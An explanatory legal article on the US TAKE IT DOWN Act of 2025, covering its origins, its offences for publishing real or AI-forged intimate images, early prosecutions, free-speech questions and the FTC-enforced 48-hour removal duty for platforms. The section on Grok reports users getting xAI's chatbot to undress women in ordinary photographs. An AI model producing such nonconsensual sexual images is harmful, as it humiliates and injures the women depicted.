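# The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025: its criminal offences and its 48-hour removal duty for platforms

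## Where the law came from and what it changed

In the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the U.S. Congress made it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, a nude or sexual image of an identifiable person without that person's consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. The Act also requires websites and apps that mainly host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this removal duty since 19 May 2026. The Act's name abbreviates "Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites and Networks".

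### The abuse

Nonconsensual intimate imagery, or NCII, is the usual name for nude or sexual images of an identifiable person that someone publishes without that person's consent. The more familiar term, "revenge porn", fits only some cases because it suggests a former partner who posts a real photograph out of spite. People also use such images for extortion or to harass a classmate, and the images no longer have to be real.

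A deepfake is an image or video that software has generated or altered to look authentic. The U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), a related bill that the Senate has passed and the House has not, opens with findings that describe two ways of making an intimate deepfake. One is to paste a person's face onto a nude body. The other is to digitally remove the clothes from an ordinary photograph, using apps or websites known as nudify tools. According to the findings, hundreds of apps can produce forgeries quickly and require no technical skill. Many more people can now become victims, because an abuser no longer needs a real intimate picture and can use a school portrait instead.

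The senators listed depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and a tendency to withdraw from life online among the effects on victims. They also said that labelling the picture as fake does not undo the harm.

It is much harder to say how many people this happens to, and the findings give no count of victims. Paris Hilton, whose ex-boyfriend leaked an explicit video of her when she was 19, said that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, as CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Her own figure gives some idea of how easy the images have become to make, but it doesn't show how often this happens to people who are not famous.

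### What a victim could do before 2025

States began passing laws against NCII around 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The highest courts of six states had upheld these laws against free-speech challenges, although one did so in an opinion that does not bind later courts. In August 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General found that every state and the District of Columbia had some protection against NCII, but that many had none against images made with software or AI. New York was an exception and let victims sue over both kinds of image. States also had trouble forcing platforms to remove images, because many platforms operate from other states or countries, outside the state's jurisdiction.

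Congress added a federal right to sue in 2022, when it renewed the Violence Against Women Act. *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a section of the U.S. Code, allows a person to sue in federal court anyone who disclosed an intimate image of them without consent. The victim must show that the defendant knew there was no consent or recklessly disregarded whether there was. A victim who wins can recover either actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs, and the judge can order the defendant to stop displaying the image. A guardian can sue on behalf of a child. Consent to the creation of an image is not consent to its distribution, and sending it to someone is not consent for that person to pass it on. The right to sue does not extend to matters of public concern, to good-faith disclosures such as a report to the police, or to commercial pornography unless its makers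 used force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion.

It is doubtful that the statute helps victims of deepfakes, because it never mentions forged images. Its definition of an "intimate visual depiction" refers to the uncovered private parts "of an identifiable individual", but those shown in a forgery belong to someone else or to no real person. In 2025, both the Congressional Research Service and the National Association of Attorneys General described the question as unsettled. Suing is also difficult, for real images as well as forged ones, if the victim doesn't know who posted the picture.

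Suing the website instead was unlikely to succeed because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. If a user uploads an intimate image and the person shown sues the site, the site can argue that someone else supplied the content. That defense can fail if the site was at least partly responsible for creating or developing the material. Section 230 does not protect sites from federal criminal charges, but the 2022 law created no crime, only a right to sue.

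So removal depended largely on the platform. Big services had their own rules against NCII and channels for reporting it, but no federal statute set a deadline for acting on a victim's report.

Copyright owners already had a stronger remedy under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which set up a type of scheme known as notice and takedown. An owner who finds an unauthorised copy of a song or video sends the hosting service a notice, and the service takes the file down. If the uploader replies with a counter-notice, the owner must go to court to pursue the claim. The law also penalises people who file frivolous claims. Even with those safeguards, the National Association of Attorneys General observed, platforms receive so many notices that they tend to remove material without assessing whether the claim is legitimate. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies the same basic scheme to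 intimate images, but without the counter-notice.

### How the bill became law

The bill grew out of a case in Aledo, Texas, in 2023. A high-school student took innocent-looking photographs of several fellow pupils, including Elliston Berry, used existing software to make the pupils appear nude, and posted the results on Snapchat from an anonymous account. The school district could not act because this happened off school grounds. The parents could not get the local sheriff's office to act either, and Texas law at the time covered deepfake videos but not manipulated photographs. Three of the pupils moved to another district.

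After several months, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, contacted Snapchat directly, and the company removed the pictures within an hour. Cruz later said that it should not take "a sitting senator getting on the phone" to get such images removed. The case is a good argument for a removal duty because Snapchat was evidently able to act fast, and the families had no way to make it do so.

Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and eleven other senators from both parties. Since 2022 Klobuchar had sponsored the SHIELD Act, a bill to strengthen the criminal law on NCII. It passed the Senate in 2024 but not the House.

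In September 2024 the sponsors tried to pass the new bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that any one senator can block. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, blocked it. His spokesperson said he objected to the bill as it stood and had been trying to work with Cruz on changes. Over the next two months, he and Cruz agreed on amendments that specified which types of website the removal duty would cover and required those sites to tell their users about it. Booker then became a co-sponsor. The final law contains provisions of both kinds. For example, it excludes email and broadband providers and requires platforms to post a plain-language notice of how to request removal.

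The Senate passed the amended bill in December 2024. The House added it to a year-end government funding package, which collapsed in a wider partisan dispute. Lawmakers then dropped several measures, including this one, to pass a funding extension, and the congressional term ended without a House vote on the bill.

Cruz reintroduced the bill as S. 146 on 16 January 2025 with 20 co-sponsors, and the Senate passed it unanimously on 13 February. Representative María Elvira Salazar had introduced a House version, H.R. 633, which the Committee on Energy and Commerce approved in early April. The House passed the Senate's bill by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April, and President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, and platforms had a year to set up a removal process.

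First Lady Melania Trump had championed the bill as a continuation of "Be Best", her campaign against cyberbullying during her husband's first term. At the signing, the president invited her to add her signature, a gesture with no legal effect. It is hard to know how many votes her support won, because the Senate had already passed the bill once without dissent before her husband returned to office.

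The bill had many other backers. The National Association of Attorneys General counted more than 100 organisations, including Microsoft and the college sports body NCAA. A House caucus release linked by the Congressional Research Service put the number above 120 and named Meta, Google, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. IBM, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had supported the bill since 2024. RAINN, a national organisation against sexual violence, also supported it. Meta and Google run some of the largest services that now have to answer removal requests, so at least some of the companies facing new obligations supported the bill.

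Not all victims' advocates fully supported the bill. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which works on behalf of people whose intimate images were published without their consent, shared the bill's aim but warned that people could abuse the removal scheme. Civil liberties groups led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation had similar objections.

### The missing right to sue

The Act leaves state laws on NCII in force, so a victim in New York can still sue under New York law. It also makes a federal agency with much wider jurisdiction than any state responsible for policing platforms. But the Act gives victims no express right to sue. Someone who finds a deepfake of themselves can ask a platform to remove it and can ask prosecutors to bring charges. If prosecutors win a conviction for publishing it, the court must order the offender to pay restitution. A victim who wants to sue for compensation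 or for a court order against the person who spread the image has to rely on state law or on the 2022 federal statute, whose reach is doubtful.

The Congressional Research Service explains that the new Act supports arguments on both sides of the older question of whether the 2022 statute covers intimate deepfakes, which the Act calls "digital forgeries". A defendant can point out that Congress created separate crimes for "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", and that courts usually presume different terms mean different things. The defendant can add that Congress knew how to cover forgeries but did not amend the 2022 statute to do so. A victim can reply that the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction and takes its definition of "intimate visual depiction" from the 2022 statute, so that statute should cover forgeries too. The victim's argument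 seems somewhat stronger, because it rests on the text of the definitions, while the defendant's rests on an inference from silence. A victim who paid a lawyer to sue would still be taking a considerable risk.

The DEFIANCE Act would remove the doubt. Under the text now before the U.S. Congress, the subject of an intimate forgery could sue anyone who knowingly did any of the following without consent:

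- disclosed the forgery;
- produced or possessed it with intent to disclose it;
- solicited and received it;
- produced it, even with no plan to share it, while knowing or recklessly disregarding that this harmed the victim or was reasonably likely to.

Defendants would be liable only if they knew of the lack of consent or recklessly disregarded it. The bill goes well beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which punishes publication and threats of publication but not the making of an image. A victim could claim a fixed $150,000, or $250,000 where the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Alternatively, the victim could claim actual damages, including the defendant's profits. To establish those profits, the victim would have to prove only gross revenue, and the defendant would have to prove any deductions. Courts could add punitive damages and order the defendant to delete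 the images. Victims would have ten years to sue from the day they discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever came later. These remedies would be of little help against an anonymous maker, and according to the bill's own findings, victims may be unable to determine who created the content.

The main recorded criticism of the DEFIANCE Act concerns platforms. In June 2024 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, called an earlier version too broad and said that platforms making good-faith efforts to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits, according to the tracking site Semblen in *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a tech policy group, supports the bill because it is aimed at the makers and distributors of forgeries and not at platforms. The bill does not exempt platforms by name, but it requires that a defendant act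 knowingly and leaves Section 230 unchanged, so the worry looks overstated. Fight for the Future, which opposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, backs the bill in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* as a way to help victims that does not lead to censorship.

An earlier version of the proposal passed the Senate in 2024 but failed in the House. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, reintroduced it in May 2025, within days of the TAKE IT DOWN Act being signed. The Senate passed its version by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026. Hilton went to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a House vote. As of 2 December, Semblen still listed the bill as waiting at the House desk without a vote. Fight for the Future warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not take up the bill before Congress adjourns.

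## The crimes of publishing and threatening to publish intimate images

The Act gives victims no express right to sue, so enforcing it against the people who spread intimate images depends on federal prosecutors, who must prove every element of an offence beyond a reasonable doubt. Section 2 creates four publication offences, which cover real images and forgeries of adults and of minors, and also punishes threats to publish.

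### What prosecutors must prove

Every publication offence requires the defendant to have used an "interactive computer service", which means almost any website or app, to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person. A person can be identifiable by their face, a birthmark or another recognisable feature, so cropping out the head may not help the defendant. The image must show sexually explicit conduct, sexual fluids or certain uncovered body parts, chiefly the genitals, the anus or a woman's nipples, as the law professor Jess Miers explains in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*. An ordinary picture of someone in underwear does not qualify.

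For a real image of an adult, the text enacted by the U.S. Congress requires four more things:

- someone made or obtained the image in circumstances where the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person shown could expect privacy;
- that person did not voluntarily expose what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- what the image depicts is not a matter of public concern;
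- the defendant meant the publication to cause harm, or it did harm the person shown, for example psychologically, financially or in reputation.

For a forgery of an adult, the offence requires a lack of consent instead of an expectation of privacy, and the other three requirements stay the same. The change makes sense because a forged picture was not taken in a private moment. Consent must be affirmative, conscious and voluntary, and free from force, fraud or coercion. As under the 2022 statute, agreeing to the making or private sharing of an image does not amount to consent to its publication.

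Prosecutors can meet the harm requirement by proving either that the person intended harm or that the publication caused it. Someone who posts a picture as a joke can therefore be guilty if it causes the victim distress, and someone who posts it out of spite can be guilty even if the victim never finds out.

When the image shows a minor, the prosecutor must prove intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The tests of consent, privacy, public concern and actual harm that apply to images of adults do not apply. The Act also excludes images that already count as child pornography or as obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, which other federal laws punish. Those laws don't usually cover mere nudity, according to Miers, so the new offences mainly add nude images of minors that are not sexually explicit as the older laws define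 it. A forged nude of a classmate in an ordinary pose could fall into this group.

Several exceptions apply to all four offences. Police and intelligence agencies may handle the images in authorised work. People may disclose them reasonably and in good faith to the police, in court proceedings, for medical, scientific or educational purposes, to report unlawful content or unwelcome conduct, or to get help after receiving an unsolicited image. A disclosure reasonably intended to help the person shown is also lawful, and so is publishing an image of oneself.

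The maximum prison terms are short by federal standards. A court can impose a fine as well as prison, or a fine alone.

| Offence | Adult shown | Minor shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing a real image or a forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

Besides restitution, a conviction for publication brings mandatory forfeiture. The offender loses the material, any proceeds, and personal property used to commit the crime, which could include a phone or a computer. The Act provides for neither restitution nor forfeiture when the conviction is for threats alone.

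### A fake nude of a colleague

Suppose a man copies a colleague's photograph from their employer's website, runs it through a nudify tool and posts the realistic result on a public forum under her name. She never consented, she never exposed herself in public, and the picture is not a matter of public concern. If it humiliates her, or if he meant it to, he has committed the adult forgery offence and faces up to two years in prison.

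A digital forgery must be indistinguishable from an authentic image "when viewed as a whole by a reasonable person", so an obvious cartoon of someone does not qualify, however cruel it is. A realistic fake with a caption saying AI made it is a harder case, because the Act does not specify whether the caption is part of the whole.

The Act does not define "publish", so it is unclear whether the offence covers sending an intimate image to one friend in a private message. The Congressional Research Service notes that a dictionary meaning such as "to make generally known" would exclude such a message. But at least one federal court, interpreting a different part of the same statute, treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing. A judge who found the word ambiguous might apply the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

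A person who only threatens to publish a fake intimate image of an adult faces up to 18 months in prison if the threat is meant to intimidate, coerce, extort or distress. The Act does not require the image to exist yet. The maximum is six months lower than for threatening to publish a real image, which is odd because a victim who has not seen the image may not know whether it is real.

If the colleague is running for mayor and the fake shows her in bed with a property developer, the defendant could argue that the picture concerns politics. The Supreme Court has defined public concern broadly in First Amendment cases, to include any political or social matter and any subject of legitimate news interest. But the Act's test is whether "what is depicted" is a matter of public concern, and a prosecutor could reply that an invented sexual encounter is not news about anyone.

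The defense is stronger for real images. In a note added to Miers's article, the blog's host, Eric Goldman, raises the case of Anthony Weiner, a politician who sent women explicit messages and could have kept denying it if they had been unable to show the evidence. The exception for good-faith reports of "unsolicited or unwelcome conduct" might protect such a recipient, but it is unclear whether posting the picture publicly online would count as a report.

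Finally, if he makes the picture and keeps it on his phone, he has committed no crime under the Act, which punishes only publication and threats, although Miers describes it as criminalising the creation of such images. Federal law treats sexual images of children very differently. *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years' Imprisonment* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) reports that a Utah man received a five-year sentence in September 2026 after officers found digitally altered abuse images on his phone. For images of adults, the DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue over some private forgeries without making them a crime.

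### Grok and the people who make the images

The gap matters because people can now make such an image with a one-sentence request. In early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress the women in ordinary photographs. *Fake Images and Real Victims*, an article by the journalist Peter Beck in the newsletter Court Watch, describes users who posted such requests in the comments under women's pictures.

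Requesting or generating the image is not a crime under the Act. If Grok returns the image in a private chat and the user never posts it, nobody has published it. If it appears in a public thread, someone has published it, but the Act doesn't settle whether the publisher is the user who requested it or the company whose software posted it. The Act would normally not cover an image that shows the woman in a bikini, even if she finds it degrading.

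A company in xAI's position could not rely on Section 230 against a criminal charge. The Act extends a 1996 defense to those who merely provide access to a network or system they do not control. According to the Congressional Research Service, few courts have interpreted that defense, and it seems to depend on whether the provider owns or controls the site where the image appeared. It would probably not protect a company whose chatbot posts on the company's own network. The prosecutor's main difficulty would be proving that the company published the image "knowingly", which typically requires actual awareness of what the material is. Miers suggests that a removal request for a particular image could give a platform that knowledge, so one that ignored the request might risk a criminal charge as well as action by the FTC. No prosecutor is known to have brought a charge on this basis.

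Officials who want to stop the tools that make these images have had to use means other than section 2. Beck reports that in July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps from their stores. The FTC has also written to nudify companies, but about the removal duty. These efforts may do more than section 2 can to prevent images from being made, because they don't depend on someone posting the result.

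### The prosecutions so far

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 and became the first person convicted under the Act. Between December 2024 and June 2025 he harassed at least six women, according to the U.S. Department of Justice in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used AI to make pornographic videos of at least one victim with her father, which he sent to her co-workers. He threatened to circulate explicit images of the women unless their mothers sent him nude photographs of themselves. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual images and posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse.

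Beck reports that one of the women had confided in Strahler as a friend, not knowing that he was sending the messages. Local police questioned him, he admitted sending them, and a court ordered him to stay away from her. But the messages resumed about three months later, well before the Act took effect.

A judge later sentenced Strahler to 15 years, the Ohio broadcaster WHIO reported. The US attorney, Dominick Gerace, presented the sentence as a result of the new law and a warning that "significant prison time" would follow such conduct. But the Act can explain only a small part of the sentence. According to Beck, the indictment contained one count of publishing digital forgeries, two of cyberstalking and one of producing child abuse material. The forgery count concerned adults and carried at most two years, so at least 13 of the 15 years must come from the older offences. The Act also became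 law only in the last weeks of Strahler's campaign and could not apply to anything he had published earlier.

Prosecutors won a nine-year sentence for similar conduct without the Act. James Florence, who shared thousands of fake explicit images of his victims, was sentenced in July 2025 for cyberstalking and possessing child pornography, as the U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women* (2025). The Act adds most where a person posts forgeries without stalking or threatening anyone or targeting children.

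In May 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas, in separate complaints. According to the U.S. Department of Justice in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, Shannon posted at least 360 albums of forged images of about 90 women, which drew millions of views. Hernandez allegedly posted about 113 albums of some 50 women, including women who are not public figures. His albums began with ordinary pictures that changed into nude or sexual ones, and Beck reports that one used graduation photographs from a school yearbook. Both complaints count only albums posted since about 19 May 2025, the day the Act became law. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted, and both are presumed innocent.

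The Justice Department has also used the Act against websites. In June 2026 it seized the domains of CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women and let visitors browse by tags such as "rape" and "degradation". This was the first seizure of a domain under the Act, according to the department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. A federal judge issued the warrant after finding probable cause that the domains were being used for crimes under the Act. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France, and French police arrested a man in Nice on French charges.

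Seizing a domain can stop a site even when its operator lives abroad, but the operator can try to move the same files to another address. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office said in *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) that it would watch for such moves after it seized the 12 domains on 14 September. The sites had sold or published forgeries of about 1,200 people, most of them women in public life. The office prosecutes under New York law, so a state can also act against large sites without the federal Act.

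Beck doubts that the law will do much about isolated offenders, such as a former boyfriend or a classmate who makes a few pictures of one person. Of the three defendants he had counted by the summer of 2026, two were prolific publishers and the third, Strahler, had carried on after repeated police intervention. Supporters see the early cases as a deterrent. Senator Klobuchar said that the first conviction "sends a clear message" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction*). They may be right, but three defendants are too few to show it. Beck's doubt seems reasonable for now, since federal prosecutors have limited time and the maximum sentence for a single forgery is low.

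### Free speech and the wording of the offences

No court is known to have ruled on whether the criminal part of the Act is constitutional. Strahler pleaded guilty, so his case did not test the question, and a judge does not decide it by finding probable cause for a warrant. The Brooklyn cases could produce the first ruling if either defendant challenges the law.

A free-speech challenge to the Act would probably begin by arguing that it punishes images because of their content. A court could therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The Congressional Research Service points to state laws that six high courts upheld against free-speech challenges, most of them under strict scrutiny. Like those laws, the Act requires a guilty state of mind, protects only identifiable people and excludes matters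 of public concern.

These precedents are good support for the offences involving real images but somewhat weaker support for the forgery offences, which have no privacy element, because a forgery reveals nothing true about the person's body. For those offences, the government would probably have to rely more on the harm a convincing falsehood does to someone's reputation and peace of mind.

Miers argues that the Act goes too far here. It allows a conviction on the basis of reputational harm without proof that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which a public figure would need to win a libel suit. For real images, it is enough that the publisher "reasonably should have known" about the expectation of privacy, a carelessness standard. This second point is a fair criticism of the text. The libel comparison is weaker for forgeries, because a person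 who knowingly publishes a digital forgery ordinarily knows that the scene is false.

Some of Miers's other criticisms are less persuasive. Miers says the Act does not specify who must suffer the harm, but when the prosecutor relies on actual harm, the text requires harm "to the identifiable individual". Miers also worries about obvious satire of politicians, but a picture that a reasonable person can see is fake is not a digital forgery. If the picture is realistic, the prosecutor must prove that it does not depict a matter of public concern. A prosecutor who takes a narrow view of public concern could still bring charges over a realistic satirical image, and the defendant might win only after a trial.

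Miers also criticises the "indistinguishable" standard, saying it could cover images that no viewer believed were real. The opposite worry is that it lets crude or labelled fakes escape. Prosecutors have so far read it broadly. Beck reports that one of Strahler's victims could tell the images were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched. Hernandez's albums allegedly showed the ordinary picture turning into the sexual one, and CFAKE.com had "fake" in its name. If courts accept these as forgeries, the question will be whether the picture itself looks real, and a label will not protect the person who posts it. That reading would serve victims better, since a label does little to reduce the humiliation.

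Adult performers face a different problem because the Act does not protect a person who voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. Miers warns that a court could take those words to mean the body parts or the type of sexual act, so anyone who had ever sold intimate images might lose protection for all their intimate images, including private ones. The words more naturally refer to the particular scene. A performer who sold one video has not exposed what happened in a private recording, and certainly not a scene that software invented. Still, a defendant could invoke the rule of lenity, and Congress could have avoided the argument by writing "the image" instead.

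The most serious drafting complaint comes from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group, which objects to the exception for a person who publishes an intimate image "of himself or herself". Read literally, the exception protects a man who films himself having sex with his girlfriend and posts the video after they separate, because he appears in it too. This is one of the most familiar forms of revenge porn. The exception also covers forgeries, so a man could try to escape liability by adding his own likeness to the fake.

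Prosecutors could answer that the exception exists to protect people who share pictures of themselves, including teenagers, and that Congress cannot have meant to exempt such an obvious abuse. They could also argue that a video of two people is an image of the girlfriend too, and that the exception does not address publishing images of someone else. This reading probably fits the Act's purpose better, but a criminal defendant is entitled to rely on the Act's words. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exception to images that show nobody else.

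## The 48-hour removal duty and how the FTC enforces it

A prosecution can take many months, and the image may stay online throughout. Section 3 of the Act gives victims a quicker remedy that works even if nobody knows who posted the image. If the colleague in the earlier example finds the fake nude of herself on the public forum, she can send the forum a removal request, and the forum must take the image down within 48 hours.

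### Which services have to comply

The duty applies to "covered platforms", which the U.S. Congress defined to include any website, app or other online service that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for user-generated content, such as messages, videos, images, games or audio. The term also includes any such service open to the public that publishes, curates, hosts or makes available NCII in the regular course of its business.

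The definition leaves out broadband providers and email. It also leaves out services that mainly offer content chosen by the provider, if their chat or comment features merely accompany that content, so a newspaper site with reader comments would normally fall outside the Act. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) reports that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative counts this exclusion among its main concerns about the law. The concern is only partly justified, because the exclusion does not protect a site that regularly publishes NCII, even if the operator selects every picture personally. But a site that mainly publishes its own material and posts one such image is probably still exempt from the duty.

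Nonprofits have to comply too. They are often outside the FTC's jurisdiction, but the Act extends it to them for this duty. The Act has no exemption for small services, so a volunteer-run forum has the same 48 hours as Facebook.

It is less clear how much user content makes a service "primarily" a forum for it. The law firm ZwillGen, in *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), warns that collaboration tools, hosting services and community forums could all qualify, depending on how the FTC reads the word. A legal commentary on Mondaq adds that the test applies to each service, not to the whole company. Google's email is therefore exempt, but YouTube is not. Google Search is a harder case because a search engine mostly points to pages on other sites, though Harlan and colleagues treat it as a covered platform. One of the main objections to the law is that the definition has no exception for private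 or encrypted messages.

### What the victim sends and when the clock starts

The colleague's request must be in writing and include:

- her physical or electronic signature;
- enough information for the forum to find the picture;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the forum decide this;
- contact details.

The person depicted can authorise someone else, such as a lawyer, to send the removal request for her. The request does not have to identify who posted the picture or show that it harmed her, though a prosecutor might have to prove harm. Section 3 refers only to "intimate visual depictions", but the FTC's business guide includes forgeries, which is consistent with the Act's definitions.

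The 48 hours start when the forum receives a valid request, even if no moderator has opened it yet, and the forum must act sooner if it can. The Act doesn't define "valid", and ZwillGen describes two plausible readings. Under the first, a request is valid once it contains the required items, whether or not the forum has checked the claim. Under the second, it is valid only if the picture is in fact nonconsensual, so the forum has to make some judgment first.

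Despite the short deadline, the Act's text gives some support for letting platforms judge whether a request is valid. The victim has to supply information that helps the platform "determine" the lack of consent. The Act also shields a platform from claims over a good-faith removal only where unlawful publication is "apparent" from the facts or circumstances. The FTC seems to expect some refusals, since its guide advises platforms to tell people why they did not remove an image. Still, a cautious moderator will probably remove the image in a doubtful case, because a platform risks a penalty for wrongly refusing a request but is usually safe from a lawsuit over a wrongful removal and does not have to offer the uploader an appeal.

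### Finding the copies

Within the same 48 hours, the forum must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies" of the picture. The law firm Orrick says in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that it is unclear which efforts are reasonable. The FTC repeats the Act's wording in its guide but then goes further, telling platforms that they "must find and remove these copies" and that victims do not need to report each one. A platform that searched properly but missed a copy could fairly argue that the Act requires only reasonable efforts.

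The usual method is hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. The forum computes the hash of the reported picture, compares it with the hashes of other files on its servers, and removes those that match. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so a copy that someone has cropped or saved at a lower quality will not match, even if people can barely see the difference.

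Perceptual hashing partly solves this problem. It computes the fingerprint from what the picture looks like, such as its pattern of light and dark areas, so similar pictures get similar hashes. Orrick recommends that platforms consider it because it can detect altered copies. But *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says edited versions can still get past it. Light compression tends to change a perceptual hash only slightly, while a heavy crop can change it a lot. A platform can accept looser matches to catch more edited copies, but it will also flag more unrelated pictures.

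The legal duty may cover fewer copies than the technology can detect. A cropped picture is not obviously an "identical" copy, so the colleague might have to send a new request for it. She might also have to send one if the man runs her photograph through the nudify tool again and gets a different fake. Harlan and colleagues warn that abusers can quickly make and post new variants once they notice a victim's efforts to remove the old ones. The Act also does not require the forum to block later uploads of a picture it has removed, although the FTC encourages platforms to use hashing to do so.

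A removal request applies only to the platform that receives it. To stop the picture from spreading elsewhere, the colleague can register it with StopNCII, a voluntary hash registry for images of adults. Participating companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit and X, can then use the hash to keep the picture off their services.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a free service, also called *Take It Down*, that is separate from the Act's removal process. It is for people whose intimate images date from before they turned 18. The user's device computes a hash of the image and sends only the hash to NCMEC, so nobody there sees the picture. The service finds only exact copies, and only on the public or unencrypted services of participating platforms. Its advantage is that a teenager can use it before anyone has posted the picture, whereas a removal request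 under the Act requires someone to find the posted image first. The Act's removal duty, however, applies whether or not a platform agrees to it.

### Penalties, guidance and the right to sue

If the forum ignores the request, the FTC can take it to court. The Act treats a failure to "reasonably comply" as a breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, which allows the agency to seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The agency usually cannot seek such penalties for a first breach of the general ban on unfair practices. Under the FTC Act, each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation, so one picture left up for 30 days could in theory cost the forum almost $1.6 million. The agency would have to show that the forum knew, or should be taken to have known, that its conduct broke the rule.

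The law firm Reed Smith, in *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, thinks violations are easy to prove. It says the FTC can check whether a platform has posted the required notice of its removal process, and that one complaint showing a valid request and a picture still online would be enough to prove a failure to remove. The firm is right about the notice, but its claim about a single complaint seems too strong, because a platform with a sound process that missed one request could argue that it had reasonably complied.

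Some of the FTC's guidance goes further than the statute, as the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* points out. The Act requires a clear and conspicuous notice, in plain language, of how to request removal. The business guide adds that platforms should:

- give people without an account an easy way to submit a request;
- consider letting users send one directly from the photo or video;
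- give each request a number so that the victim can track it;
- tell the victim whether they removed the image;
- consider sharing hashes with StopNCII or NCMEC.

In a May 2026 blog post, the FTC also told platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance. This advice does not bind platforms as the Act does, and failing to number a request is not a violation by itself. But a platform without such records would find it harder to show that it acted in time.

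The colleague has no express right to sue the forum under section 3. She can complain to the FTC if the forum misses the deadline, or if its request form is broken or impossible to find. According to an FTC consumer alert, parents can report for a child, and anyone else can report with the victim's permission. The FTC does not remove images itself, so a complaint may lead to a penalty without getting the picture taken down any sooner.

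Section 230 makes a private lawsuit against the forum even harder. The Act does not amend that law and mentions it only to borrow a definition, so the forum could still rely on it if the colleague sued. The forum might also raise Section 230 against the FTC, because the law's exception for federal criminal law does not cover civil penalty cases. The FTC seems to have the stronger argument, because the removal duty would mean almost nothing if Section 230 defeated it, and courts often apply a later, more specific statute over an earlier, general one. No court is known to have decided the question. State takedown laws are in a weaker position, because Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it.

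### Letters to platforms and nudify companies

On 11 May 2026 FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies to remind them of the 19 May deadline. They included Meta, TikTok, X, Reddit, Apple, Amazon and the dating companies Bumble and Match Group. The letters make it hard for the companies to claim later that they did not know about the law. On 19 May the FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty and opened a complaint site, also called Take It Down.

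On 20 May the agency sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. JURIST reported in *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) that the agency did not name them publicly. According to the FTC's 2026 letter template, staff had "reason to believe" that each recipient was a covered platform and had failed to provide a way to request removal. In the letters, staff asked for a reply within 48 hours but made no formal finding of a violation.

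Some nudify tools are probably not covered platforms, and the letters do not explain which part of the definition applies. A tool with a public gallery of users' creations could be a forum for user-generated content, but one that sends each picture only to the customer who ordered it does not fit that description well. The FTC could reasonably argue that such a company regularly "makes available" NCII. But a removal request must concern an image "published on the covered platform", and a privately delivered picture may not qualify. The victim would also have no way to locate it. So even if the FTC is right about coverage, the removal duty would do little about private images.

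The FTC could also enforce the general ban on unfair practices, which its letters cite along with a 2018 case against Emp Media. In that case, the agency alleged that disclosing people's intimate images and personal information without consent was unfair. This older power might work better than the removal duty against companies that make the images, because the duty was designed for companies that host them.

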